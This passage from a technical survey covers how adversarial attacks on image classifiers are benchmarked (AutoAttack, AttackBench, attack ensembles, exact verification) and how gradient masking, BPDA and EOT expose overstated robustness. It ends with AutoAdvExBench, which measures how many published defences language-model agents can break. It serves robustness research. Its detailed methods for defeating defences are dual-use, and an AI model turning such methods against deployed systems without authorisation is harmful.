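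- **The attack and every departure from its standard settings.** "AutoAttack" should mean all four attacks with 100 iterations and 5,000 queries. Name a shorter version by its parts.
- **Robust accuracy after each attack in the sequence.** A large drop at Square Attack is a sign that the gradient attacks were failing.
- **The lowest figure from any valid attack, next to the AutoAttack figure.** Include results from adaptive attacks and from other researchers.
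- **The sampling margin.** For a comparison of two models on the same images, give the two counts of images on which only one model is robust.
- **The average number of forward and backward passes per image, and the running time with the hardware used.**
- **The model's weights, the code and the adversarial images.** Anyone can then verify the attack's successes.

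## Comparing attacks by cost and across perturbation sizes

Robust accuracy at one ε is a poor way to compare attacks, because one attack can be better at a small ε and another at a large one. Papers that introduce attacks also test them on different models and with different amounts of computation, so their reported results are hard to compare. Two recent benchmarks compare attacks over all perturbation sizes and limit the number of passes each attack can make through the model.

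### From distances to a curve

A tester can plot robust accuracy against ε using the distances from a minimum-norm attack. The curve starts at the accuracy without an attack and drops a little at each measured distance.

The table gives the distances that two attacks might find on five correctly classified images.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
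| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Robust accuracy under attack A falls from 100% to 80% at ε = 0.2, then to 60% at 0.5, 40% at 0.6, 20% at 1.0 and zero at 1.2. A looks like the stronger attack at ε = 0.25, where robust accuracy is 80% under A and 100% under B, but B looks stronger at ε = 0.45, where robust accuracy is 80% under A and 60% under B.

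The last column gives the best result for each image from the pool of two attacks. Its curve is never above either attack's curve and is sometimes below both. At ε = 0.85, A and B each leave 40% of the images robust, but only 20% are robust to both. Scionis and colleagues call this lowest curve the attack frontier.

### The Attack Optimality Index

The area under the curve summarizes it in a single number, which is smaller for a stronger attack. The area is measured up to ε_min, the perturbation size at which the pool's best curve reaches zero, which is 1.0 in the example.

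The area equals the average distance over all test images, with any distance above ε_min counted as ε_min. Images that the model misclassifies without an attack count as zero.

- Best of both: (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0)/5 = 0.60
- Attack A: (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 1.0)/5 = 0.66
- Attack B: (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 1.0)/5 = 0.68

An attack that never succeeded would leave a flat curve, whose area is the accuracy without an attack times ε_min. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) measures how much of the possible reduction from that area an attack achieves:

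AOI = (clean accuracy × ε_min − area of the attack) / (clean accuracy × ε_min − area of the best curve)

Attack A's index is (1 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.85, and attack B's is 0.32/0.40 = 0.80. An attack's index is 1 if it finds the pool's smallest perturbation for every image. When attacks are tested on several models, an attack's overall score is the average of its indices for each model.

One very robust image can change the index a lot. Suppose both attacks had found a distance of 3 for image 5. Then ε_min would be 3, A would score 0.95 and B would score 0.96. Both scores rise because the possible reduction is much larger, and the order reverses because A's distance of 1.2 for image 4 now counts in full. In a large test set, one image has less effect on the areas, but the hardest image still determines ε_min.

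### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues introduced this index in AttackBench, where they call it optimality. Their 102 implementations cover 20 attacks and come from six software libraries and the original code. The five CIFAR-10 models were an undefended network, one with a certified defence, two with forms of adversarial training and one that obscures its gradients. The four ImageNet models were an undefended network and three adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet they left out many implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10. (The paper gives a total of 815 experiments, but its own counts add up to 650.)

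AttackBench wraps each model in code that counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit of 2,000 passes on an image, the wrapper returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack makes no further progress but can still finish without an error. The wrapper also keeps the smallest successful perturbation, because some implementations return the last image they produced instead of the best one.

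The table shows the two highest-scoring attacks for each norm, with CIFAR-10 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet | Second on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero | FMN |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 90.9 | APGD | PDPGD |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9 | APGD, 92.9 | DDN | targeted APGD |
| L∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6 | APGD, 97.5 | targeted APGD | PDPGD |

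APGD did well even though it had to divide its passes among runs at different perturbation limits. Under L1 and L2, the leading attacks on CIFAR-10 are still about seven points short of the pool's best result, so combining attacks should help most there.

Attacks with the same limit on passes can still differ in running time. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code used 1,530 passes per image and took 711.5 seconds, while a PGD implementation used 1,990 passes and took 281.8 seconds. On ImageNet, APGD from a different library, AdvLib, took 334.0 seconds, almost the same as FMN at 335.2. The original APGD code therefore seems to cause much of the delay, and differences in running time reflect the software as much as the algorithm.

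### One attack, several implementations

Two implementations of the same attack can score very differently. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 with its original code and 25.6 in the ART library. ART defaults to five random starts instead of one, and the extra starts use up the allowed passes through the model at large perturbation limits before the outer search reaches smaller ones.

The differences on ImageNet were just as large. AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9 under L2 and 97.0 under L∞, while the original code scored 36.2 and 39.1. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy. The choice of loss is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the eleven ImageNet models that Xie and colleagues tested had almost the same average robust accuracy under APGD with either loss.

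Some versions of FAB and the Carlini and Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them. This takes two backward passes, while subtracting the logits first takes one, so these versions complete fewer iterations within the same limit.

Cinà and colleagues also found outright errors:

- The original code of an attack by Brendel and Bethge crashes if any image in a batch is still correctly classified after initialisation.
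- DeepFool in TorchAttacks can request a class that doesn't exist.
- FMN in Foolbox can crash in the L0 projection.

An attack with no limit on perturbation size should succeed on every image, because it can replace the image completely. A lower success rate means the attack isn't working as intended. Foolbox's version of the Brendel and Bethge attack succeeded on only 38.0% of the CIFAR-10 images under L1. Anyone comparing a new attack with an older one should therefore check this success rate first, and name the library and settings used for the older attack.

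### Dividing the passes among several attacks

AttackBench gives every attack the same number of passes and scores each one separately. Scionis and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed total number of passes among an ensemble of several attacks. They collected 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, then used 17 to build the ensembles and the other 13 to test them. Each test used 1,000 images.

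They first ran every attack in their pool for up to 1,000 passes per run, and recorded the smallest perturbation after every ten passes. The pool also included up to five random restarts of each attack and runs aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. From these records they could calculate the index of any ensemble without running its attacks again.

The ensembles come from a greedy procedure:

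1. Start with no passes for any attack.
2. For every possible increase, calculate how much it would raise the average AOI on the 17 models, and divide by the number of passes added.
3. Make the increase with the highest gain per pass.
4. Repeat until the total runs out or no increase helps.

Suppose 200 passes for one attack would raise the index by 0.8 points and 1,000 passes for another would raise it by 2 points. The procedure chooses the first attack because it gains 0.4 points per 100 passes, compared with 0.2 for the second. AutoAE uses a similar rule but counts the images broken at a single ε. Neither rule guarantees the best division of passes among attacks.

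Scionis and colleagues built three ensembles, which use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image (they call passes "queries"). Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so a tester can extend a run without starting again. The table shows how the largest ensemble divides its 12,000 passes. A dash means the pool had no version of the attack for that norm.

| Attack | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
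| σ-zero | 8,500 | – | – | – |
| APGD-min | – | 9,000 | 2,900 | 7,500 |
| PDPGD | 3,200 | 2,700 | 0 | 3,500 |
| PDGD | – | – | 6,100 | – |
| ALMA | – | 0 | 3,000 | – |
| FMN | 300 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| DDN | – | – | 0 | – |

DDN, which ranked first under L2 in AttackBench, received no passes. An attack that scores high on its own adds little if the other attacks find equally small perturbations for the same images.

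The stated totals don't include running the whole pool of attacks on the 17 models beforehand. Users of the published ensembles don't have to repeat that work, but someone who adds an attack must run it on all 17.

### How the ensembles compare with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues made a curve for AutoAttack by running it on each model at ten values of ε and connecting the results with straight lines. Nine of the values were based on percentiles of the best-known distances, and the tenth was the usual limit. The next table compares the AOI of this curve with that of their ensembles on the 13 test models. The margins are the ensemble's AOI minus AutoAttack's, in percentage points.

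| Norm | Matched or beat AutoAttack, 4,000 passes | Matched or beat AutoAttack, 12,000 passes | Range of margins, 12,000 passes | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 0.00 to 2.05 | 1.12 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | −0.04 to 4.75 | 2.42 |
| L∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.18 to 0.95 | 0.34 |

At the usual limits, where no interpolation is needed, the L∞ result reverses in AutoAttack's favour. With 12,000 passes, the ensembles reduced robust accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did on all 13 models under L2 and on 10 under L1, but on only five under L∞. On average, the ensembles lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack under L2 and 0.6 points more under L1, while AutoAttack lowered it by 0.2 points more under L∞.

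The table gives example results for six of the test models. Each cell lists the model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, then under the 12,000-pass ensemble.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Rade | 5.3%, 4.4% | 65.7%, 65.3% | 57.6%, 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Rebuffi | 14.7%, 15.0% | 67.3%, 66.7% | 61.9%, 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom | 4.7%, 4.7% | 59.3%, 58.6% | 51.0%, 51.5% |
| ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz | 34.5%, 32.0% | 20.3%, 15.5% | 53.9%, 54.1% |
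| ImageNet, Singh | 36.1%, 35.7% | 31.6%, 27.4% | 53.8%, 54.0% |
| ImageNet, Engstrom | 6.8%, 6.7% | 4.3%, 3.4% | 32.2%, 33.1% |

The most important difference between the attacks is in the L2 results on ImageNet. Out of 1,000 images, AutoAttack missed at least 39 to 48 that the ensemble broke, depending on which of three models trained to resist L∞ attacks was tested. Under L∞, AutoAttack's largest advantage over the ensemble was nine images, on Engstrom's ImageNet model.

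AutoAttack needs fewer passes than the ensemble to test one perturbation size, but more to measure a full curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. At the usual L∞ limit, AutoAttack used an average of 192 to 6,691 passes per image on the test models, compared with the ensemble's 12,000. At each perturbation size, AutoAttack needs roughly 9,727 passes times the robust accuracy, so nine evenly spaced points on the curve of a model with 90% clean accuracy would take about 39,000 passes per image.

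For measuring robust accuracy at a single L∞ perturbation limit, AutoAttack therefore takes less computation than the ensembles and is slightly stronger. The ensembles are the better choice for measuring robust accuracy across a range of perturbation sizes. On ImageNet, their L2 results also justify adding them to AutoAttack even at a single limit.

### Problems with the yardstick

The AOI compares an attack with the smallest perturbations found by any attack in the pool, and smaller ones may exist. Suppose a new attack halves the best-known distances for all five images in the earlier example, so that they range from 0.1 to 0.5 and ε_min becomes 0.5. A's index then drops from 0.85 to 0.30 and B's from 0.80 to 0.30, although neither attack has changed. An index of 99% therefore doesn't mean that an attack is within 1% of the true worst case.

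The choice of pool also favours the ensembles, because they consist entirely of attacks from the pool used to build the best-known curve, while AutoAttack isn't in that pool. If AutoAttack alone breaks an image at some ε, the curve doesn't count that success. The pool also has no gradient-free search like Square Attack, so on a defence that obscures its gradients, all the pool's attacks could miss the same adversarial examples and still score close to 100%.

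Interpolation makes the small L∞ margins uncertain. If a model has 90% clean accuracy and its best-known curve averages 35% up to ε_min, an AOI margin of 0.34 points corresponds to an average difference of 0.19 points in robust accuracy. A straight line between two measured points can easily be off by that much. Where the true curve flattens as ε grows, the line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. A fairer comparison would sample the ensemble's curve at the same ten points and connect them with straight lines too.

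The 13 test models aren't fully independent of the 17 used to build the ensembles, because nine of them come from the same paper or code repository as one of the 17. Scionis and colleagues report that the average AOI of the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, which they take as evidence that the ensembles generalise. Given the shared sources, this is good evidence that the ensembles generalise to new models from familiar families of defences, but weaker evidence that they generalise to new kinds of defence.

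### Do model rankings change with ε?

A ranking at one ε may not hold at others, which is one argument for reporting full curves. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove that for any two separate sets of ε values, one can construct data and two classifiers so that the first classifier is more robust at every value in one set and the second at every value in the other. They also found such reversals on CIFAR-10 among small networks with two convolutional layers. The table shows robust accuracy under L∞.

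| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation for L1 and L∞ | 46% | 26% | 9% |
| No defence | 40% | 1% | 0% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and fourth at 8/255. Risse and colleagues used only PGD for these figures, so a stronger attack could eliminate the difference between 8% and 9%. It is much harder to attribute the robust loss's 19-point lead over adversarial training at 8/255 to a weak attack.

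The newer models in the study by Scionis and colleagues also change rank as ε varies. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five ranks over the tested values of ε. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. These counts overstate how unreliable the usual rankings are. At a very small ε, the models rank almost as they do by clean accuracy, and at a very large one, their order depends on the few images still classified correctly. Models can also swap ranks because they are nearly tied. At the usual L∞ limit, three of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies of 57.6%, 57.9% and 58.6%.

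A more useful test is whether two models that differ clearly at the usual perturbation limit swap ranks at larger ones. Scionis and colleagues report only one L∞ pair that does. On ImageNet, a model by Rodríguez-Muñoz leads a model by Chen 54.1% to 45.3% at 4/255 but falls behind at larger limits.

Their own summary scores suggest there are more. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) divides the area under a model's curve by the area under the defence frontier. The frontier is the curve of an imaginary model that has, for each image, the largest distance of any model compared. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, a model by Gowal has the highest DOI, 87.7%, ahead of one by Cui with 83.8%. At ε = 8/255, however, the Cui model has the higher robust accuracy, 67.9% against 66.7%. The Gowal model's curve must therefore be higher at some other ε, probably above 8/255.

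The DOI avoids choosing one limit, but it gives equal weight to gains at every distance. All models in a comparison share the same denominator, so the DOI ranks them by their average distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. A gain from 20/255 to 22/255 on one image therefore counts as much as a gain from 7/255 to 9/255 on another, although only the second affects robust accuracy at the usual limit. It is also less certain at 20/255 that the changed image still shows the same object. When only a particular range of ε matters, it is better to compare the curves in that range.

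Scionis and colleagues suggest using the curves to reject weak defences early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, more passes can only lower the new curve further. The new curve will therefore stay below the established defence's measured curve, but it may not be below that defence's true curve, which may also be lower than measured.

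### Checking attacks against exact answers

Only an exact method can show how far the best-known adversarial distances are from the true minimum distances. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) uses MIPVerify, which represents a network with linear constraints and binary variables. A general-purpose solver then searches for the nearest adversarial example and proves that no closer one exists.

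They trained nine small CIFAR-10 networks, using three architectures and three training methods. On about 2,300 images, they compared the exact L∞ distances with those found by a pool of seven attacks: PGD, the related iterative method BIM, DeepFool, FGSM, the Carlini and Wagner attack, the Brendel and Bethge attack, and random noise. The table shows how much each attack overestimated the true distance on average.

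| Attack | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| All seven, best result for each image | 2.21% |
| DeepFool | 6.11% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 10.67% |
| PGD | 19.36% |
| FGSM | 31.80% |
| Brendel and Bethge | 508.66% |

With an error of 19.36%, PGD would measure a true distance of 6.8/255 as 8.1/255, and the image would wrongly count as robust at the usual limit of 8/255. With the pool's error of 2.21%, only images with a true distance between about 7.8/255 and 8/255 would be misclassified as robust.

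Combining different attacks helped here too. DeepFool, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack together overestimated the distance by 2.54%. Adding the Brendel and Bethge attack, by far the worst of these four alone, reduced the error to 2.21%, and adding the remaining three attacks made no measurable difference. More computation didn't help either, since a faster group of settings, which took about eight hours on a desktop computer for both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, had a lower error, 2.04%.

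These results are encouraging, but they don't carry over directly to the models on RobustBench. The largest CIFAR-10 network in the study had 18,234 parameters, while a WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million. The networks also classified only 32% to 56% of the images correctly. Even at this size, the experiments on both datasets took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

The pool's error was 3.1% to 4.4% on the three adversarially trained networks and 1.4% to 2.1% on the three undefended ones. These averages leave out the 16.3% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver couldn't prove that it had found the smallest perturbation. If those cases are also harder for the attacks, the true error is larger than reported.

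Marro and Lombardi found that the measured distances rise almost in proportion to the exact ones, and suggest correcting the overestimate with a fitted formula. The correction could work on similar networks, but nobody can check it on a large model whose exact distances are unknown. Testing new attacks is a safer use of their data. They published the exact distances and the adversarial examples as the UG100 dataset, so a developer can run a new attack on the same networks and calculate its AOI against the true optimum.

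## When standard attacks overstate robustness

Testers cannot check an attack on a large model against the exact answer, but they can often tell from the attack's behaviour that the search has failed. Such failures are common. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. They say the most common reason for false claims of robustness is gradient masking, which makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples.

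### How a search fails

A gradient attack works only if the gradient of its loss leads towards errors. This can go wrong in several ways:

- The gradient vanishes. Very large logits, for example, make the computer round every entry of the cross-entropy gradient to zero.
- The defence contains a step without a useful derivative. Rounding pixel values is such a step, because its output stays flat over a short range and then jumps.
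- The defence is random. Every forward pass draws new noise, and a gradient from one pass may suit only that draw.
- The defence runs a long computation, such as many rounds of noise removal, and the attacker's software differentiates it wrongly.
- The loss misses part of the defence's mechanism, such as a detector that rejects suspicious images.

In the last case the gradient is correct, so this isn't gradient masking in the strict sense, but the measured robustness is just as wrong.

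### Checks on the attack

A few extra runs expose most of these failures.

| Check | What a working attack does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on ε (255/255 in L∞) | Accuracy falls to zero | The attack can't find errors even where they must exist |
| Raise ε in stages | Accuracy never rises | The search gets lost in the larger ball |
| Use many more iterations or restarts | Accuracy hardly changes | The original search was too short |
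| Run black-box attacks on the same images | They break fewer images than the white-box attack | The gradients are misleading |
| Plot the attack loss over the run | It rises, and errors appear as it does | A flat loss suggests a useless gradient, and a rising loss without errors suggests the wrong loss |

A tester can also calculate how much an attack has left undone. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the final image and δ the perturbation so far. In an L∞ ball, ignoring the pixel range, the linear estimate of the gain still available is

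ε‖g‖₁ − g·δ

Suppose ε is 8 brightness steps, g is (3, −1) and δ is (8, 8). The formula gives 32 − 16 = 16 because the second value is at the wrong end of its range, and moving it 16 steps to the other end would raise the loss by 16. If the attack had put both values at the right ends, the result would be zero. The result is also zero when the gradient has vanished, so a failed search can look like a finished one unless the tester also checks the size of g.

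This quantity is called the first-order stationarity condition. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) uses it in a program that screens models for gradient masking before the compute-intensive attacks begin. By Talluri's own account, the program was correct for 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure does not measure how many cases of masking the program missed.

### An undefended network that seemed perfectly robust

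Gradient masking can occur in a model without a defence. The ResNet-20 in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, for example, had only ordinary training. It classifies greyscale images of ballot bubbles, each 40 by 50 pixels, as filled or unfilled. The table shows its accuracy on 1,000 images under APGD with two losses.

| Loss | ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
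| Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logit margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

At the largest limit, the attacker could turn an empty bubble into a filled one, yet the cross-entropy attack still failed. In a separate PGD test of this network, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 unmodified bubbles.

The paper traces the zeros to rounding. For one test mark, the network's logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which gave the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10^(−43), and the computation rounded this to 0. For a very similar mark, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1, which gave the wrong class a probability of about 10^(−16), enough to leave a usable gradient.

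The cross-entropy attack failed differently on another version of the ResNet-20, trained with ambiguous marks added. The network's accuracy under attack rose from 16.8% at ε = 4/255 to 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255, but true robust accuracy can't rise with ε. A VGG-16 trained on the same data had 0% accuracy at 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255, so tests that stopped at 64/255 would have missed the increase.

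If a tester had run only the cross-entropy attack on the first ResNet-20, only the result at 255/255 in the table would have proved that the attack failed. The logit margin attack shows the failure from 16/255 upwards, because it finds errors that cross-entropy missed. At 8/255 both attacks left accuracy at 100%, so even comparing the two losses at that limit would have given no reason for suspicion.

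### How much the black-box comparison catches

Square Attack uses only class scores, so a working gradient attack should break more images than Square Attack does. In Croce and Hein's 2020 results for 28 CIFAR-10 models with L∞ defences, Square Attack broke more images than APGD with cross-entropy on seven models. On all seven, robust accuracy was between 13.6 and 89.5 points lower under the full AutoAttack combination than under APGD with cross-entropy.

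On 19 of the remaining 21 models, AutoAttack lowered the cross-entropy figure by less than nine points. On the other two, the drops were 22 and 30 points. The comparison would therefore have caught seven of the nine large overestimates without wrongly flagging any other models. It missed two because Square Attack also did badly on them. A black-box attack doing worse than the white-box attack is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the gradients are good.

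A failed check shows that the white-box attack is weak, but the model may still be robust. On an MNIST model with a provable guarantee, Square Attack left 93.97% robust accuracy and the best white-box attack left 94.88%. The gradient attacks had missed some adversarial examples, but the guarantee shows that the true robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. When a black-box attack outperforms the white-box attack, testers should fix the white-box attack before drawing conclusions about the defence.

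### A stand-in for the backward pass

If attackers can't differentiate a step g in a defence, they usually use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real defence on the forward pass and replace g on the backward pass with a similar function whose derivative is useful.

The simplest stand-in is the identity, which treats the step as if it returned its input unchanged. With f for the classifier's loss, the attack uses

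gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x)

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the loss is twice the rounded value. A pixel at 0.43 becomes 0.4. Moving it to 0.44 doesn't change the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero. BPDA ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, so it gets a gradient of 2 and raises the pixel. If ε is 0.03, the pixel reaches 0.46, which rounds to 0.5, and the loss rises from 0.8 to 1.0. The attacker still measures success on the real defence, so a poor approximation of the rounding can waste steps but can't produce a false adversarial example.

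The identity works as long as the defence returns something close to its input. If a step changes the image more, the attacker can train a network to imitate it and send the gradient through that network. Sometimes the attacker can instead rewrite the step in differentiable form. Guo and colleagues had argued that JPEG compression before classification was a very effective defence. Shin and Song then wrote a differentiable version of JPEG and bypassed the defence entirely, as Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) recount in *Keep It Real*.

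### Averaging over randomness

For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws at the same image. This is expectation over transformation (EOT):

gradient = average of ∇L(f(x + δ; r_i), y) for i = 1, …, K

Here r_i is the random state of the defence in draw i. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is 0.1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. One draw has the correct sign only 54% of the time, compared with 67% for the average of 20 draws and 84% for the average of 100.

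Averaging each gradient over several random draws takes much more computation. An APGD run of 100 iterations takes 200 passes on a deterministic model, but 4,000 on a randomised one with 20 draws per gradient. This gives testers a reason to average too few draws, which leaves the gradient noisy and makes the defence look more robust than it is.

Randomness also affects the measured success rate. If an adversarial image fools a randomised defence in 30% of draws, it will appear robust in a single test 70% of the time. An attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Results for a randomised defence should therefore include how many draws each image faced and what counted as a success.

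### A loss that includes the whole defence

When the loss misses part of the defence, the attacker has to rewrite it. For a classifier with a detector, let d(x) be the detector's suspicion score and t the threshold above which it rejects an image. One suitable loss is the smaller of two quantities:

L = min(z_s − z_y, t − d(x))

L is positive only if the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the image. Suppose the wrong class leads by 2 but the suspicion score is 1 above the threshold. Then L is −1, and its gradient comes from the detector, which the attacker still has to fool. Maximizing the plain logit margin would keep widening a lead that is already sufficient.

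### AutoAttack on random models in 2020

Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to randomized defences by averaging 20 gradients per APGD step. They accepted a change in Square Attack only if it lowered the average loss over 20 forward passes, and cut that attack to 1,000 iterations to save time. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a slightly different random draw by the defence would undo the misclassification.

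The table shows six CIFAR-10 models at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

| Model | No attack | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ensemble | 82.39% | 51.48% | 45.56% |
| Yang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 84.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, without it | 87.2% | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 90.99% | 47.6% | 9.92% |
| JEM-1 | 92.31% | 41.8% | 8.15% |
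| JEM-0 | 92.82% | 19.8% | 6.36% |

The number in a JEM model's name is how many random refinement steps the model applies to an image before classifying it. Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 with the ordinary deterministic attacks, without averaging, because randomness had little influence on it. They then tested JEM-1 and JEM-10 on the same adversarial images.

In the original evaluation, ten refinement steps raised robust accuracy from 19.8% to 47.6%. On adversarial images made without taking the refinement into account, they raised it only from 6.36% to 9.92%. Most of the apparent benefit came from making the original attack harder to run.

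### Diffusion models as purifiers

Purification defences also refine an image before classification. The diffusion version first adds random noise to the image, which is supposed to mask the perturbation. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps to produce a clean image. The classifier needs no special training.

Such a defence is random and has many denoising steps, and an attacker has to send every gradient back through all of them. This takes a lot of memory and time, so testers may be tempted to approximate the gradient or average it over only a few random draws. Approximation errors can also build up across the steps. If each step turned the gradient one degree further in the same wrong direction, it would be perpendicular to the correct gradient after 90 steps.

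Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* lists its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 71.29% at 8/255, measured with the random version of AutoAttack. That is slightly below the 73.71% of RobustBench's current leader.

Lee and Kim re-evaluated the method in 2023. Räber and colleagues report that Lee and Kim broke it and proposed an improved purifier, whose listed robust accuracy is 70.47%. But they object that Lee and Kim tested the new purifier only with the attack that had broken the old one. An attack designed for the new purifier might have reduced its accuracy too.

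In 2025 work summarised by Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found that earlier tests of diffusion purifiers had computed wrong gradients through the denoising steps and had often purified each image only once. Their software, DiffBreak, computes these gradients correctly. With correct gradients and enough random draws, the purifiers' robustness collapsed, even when the defence purified an image several times and took a majority vote. Xiao and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a separate framework, DiffHammer.

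The 71.29% figure is therefore a poor guide to DiffPure's robustness, but it still appears as a baseline. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) presents its 5.34-point lead over DiffPure as an advance.

### Compression that was harder to break

Räber and colleagues studied a related defence that compresses and restores the image before classification. They suspected that the realism of the restored image mattered. Some compression models reproduce the original as closely as possible, while others generate plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to make the result look like a natural photograph.

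They attacked these defences on ImageNet with several versions of PGD. One version backpropagated through the compression model itself. Two used BPDA, which replaced the compression model with either the identity function or a trained imitation when computing gradients. In another, they tried only to make the compression model distort the image as much as possible. For models with adjustable realism, they also used gradients computed at one realism setting to attack the model at another. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 under the most effective attack on each defence.

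| Compression model | Realism | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | low | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Hyperprior | low | 0.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| HiFiC | high | 11.83% | 6.65% | 1.80% |
| CRDR | low | 16.30% | 8.60% | 4.10% |
| CRDR | high | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |
| MRIC | low | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
| MRIC | high | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |

CRDR and MRIC each use one network for both settings, so realism is the most likely cause of the difference between each model's two rows. Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic restoration itself gives some robustness, and that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference.

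The figures support the narrower claim that realism makes these attacks harder. They are less convincing as measurements of robust accuracy, because the default attack ran for only ten PGD steps and nearly all versions used cross-entropy. MRIC, which did best at 4/255, was tested only against the direct gradient attack. Even if the figures were accurate, 39.00% would be far below the 59.68% robust accuracy of the leading adversarially trained ImageNet model at the same limit.

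### Attacks designed for one defence

To build an adaptive attack, an attacker first studies how a particular defence works. People who propose a defence often run such an attack themselves, but their attack may be too weak. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose proposers had already tried adaptive attacks. They also argued that an attacker learns more from a defence's code than from a paper's imperfect description of it, as Carlini and colleagues note.

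Other attack papers broke eight, nine or ten defences at a time. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers no longer consider breaking a single defence worth publishing. A little-known defence may therefore keep its claimed robust accuracy only because nobody has had a reason to attack it.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" in 2024. It classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. A group that included Carlini and Tramèr found that the noise and the method of combining predictions were masking the gradients. Once their attack accounted for both, most of the claimed robustness disappeared. An automated attack on the same defence, in the AutoAdvExBench tests, reduced accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%.

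### Can language models write the attacks?

AutoAdvExBench measures whether a language model can do this work alone. Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences and published their code. They managed to run the code from 46 of these, which gave them 51 implementations. They also added 24 defences from a Google course on testing robustness, where the instructors had rewritten published defences as short, readable exercises.

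The attacking model has access to the paper and the code, and it receives a working forward pass, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images. It must return changed versions of the images within the limit, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original value.

Carlini and colleagues built an agent, a program that lets a model run code and react to the results, and divided the task into four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 research defences each model got through.

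| Model | Forward pass | Usable gradient | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 research defences (21%) and 13 of the 24 exercises (54%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the exercises, 18 of 24, but fewer of the research defences (the paper gives six in one place and nine in another). Readable code evidently helped a great deal, though the two sets also contain different defences.

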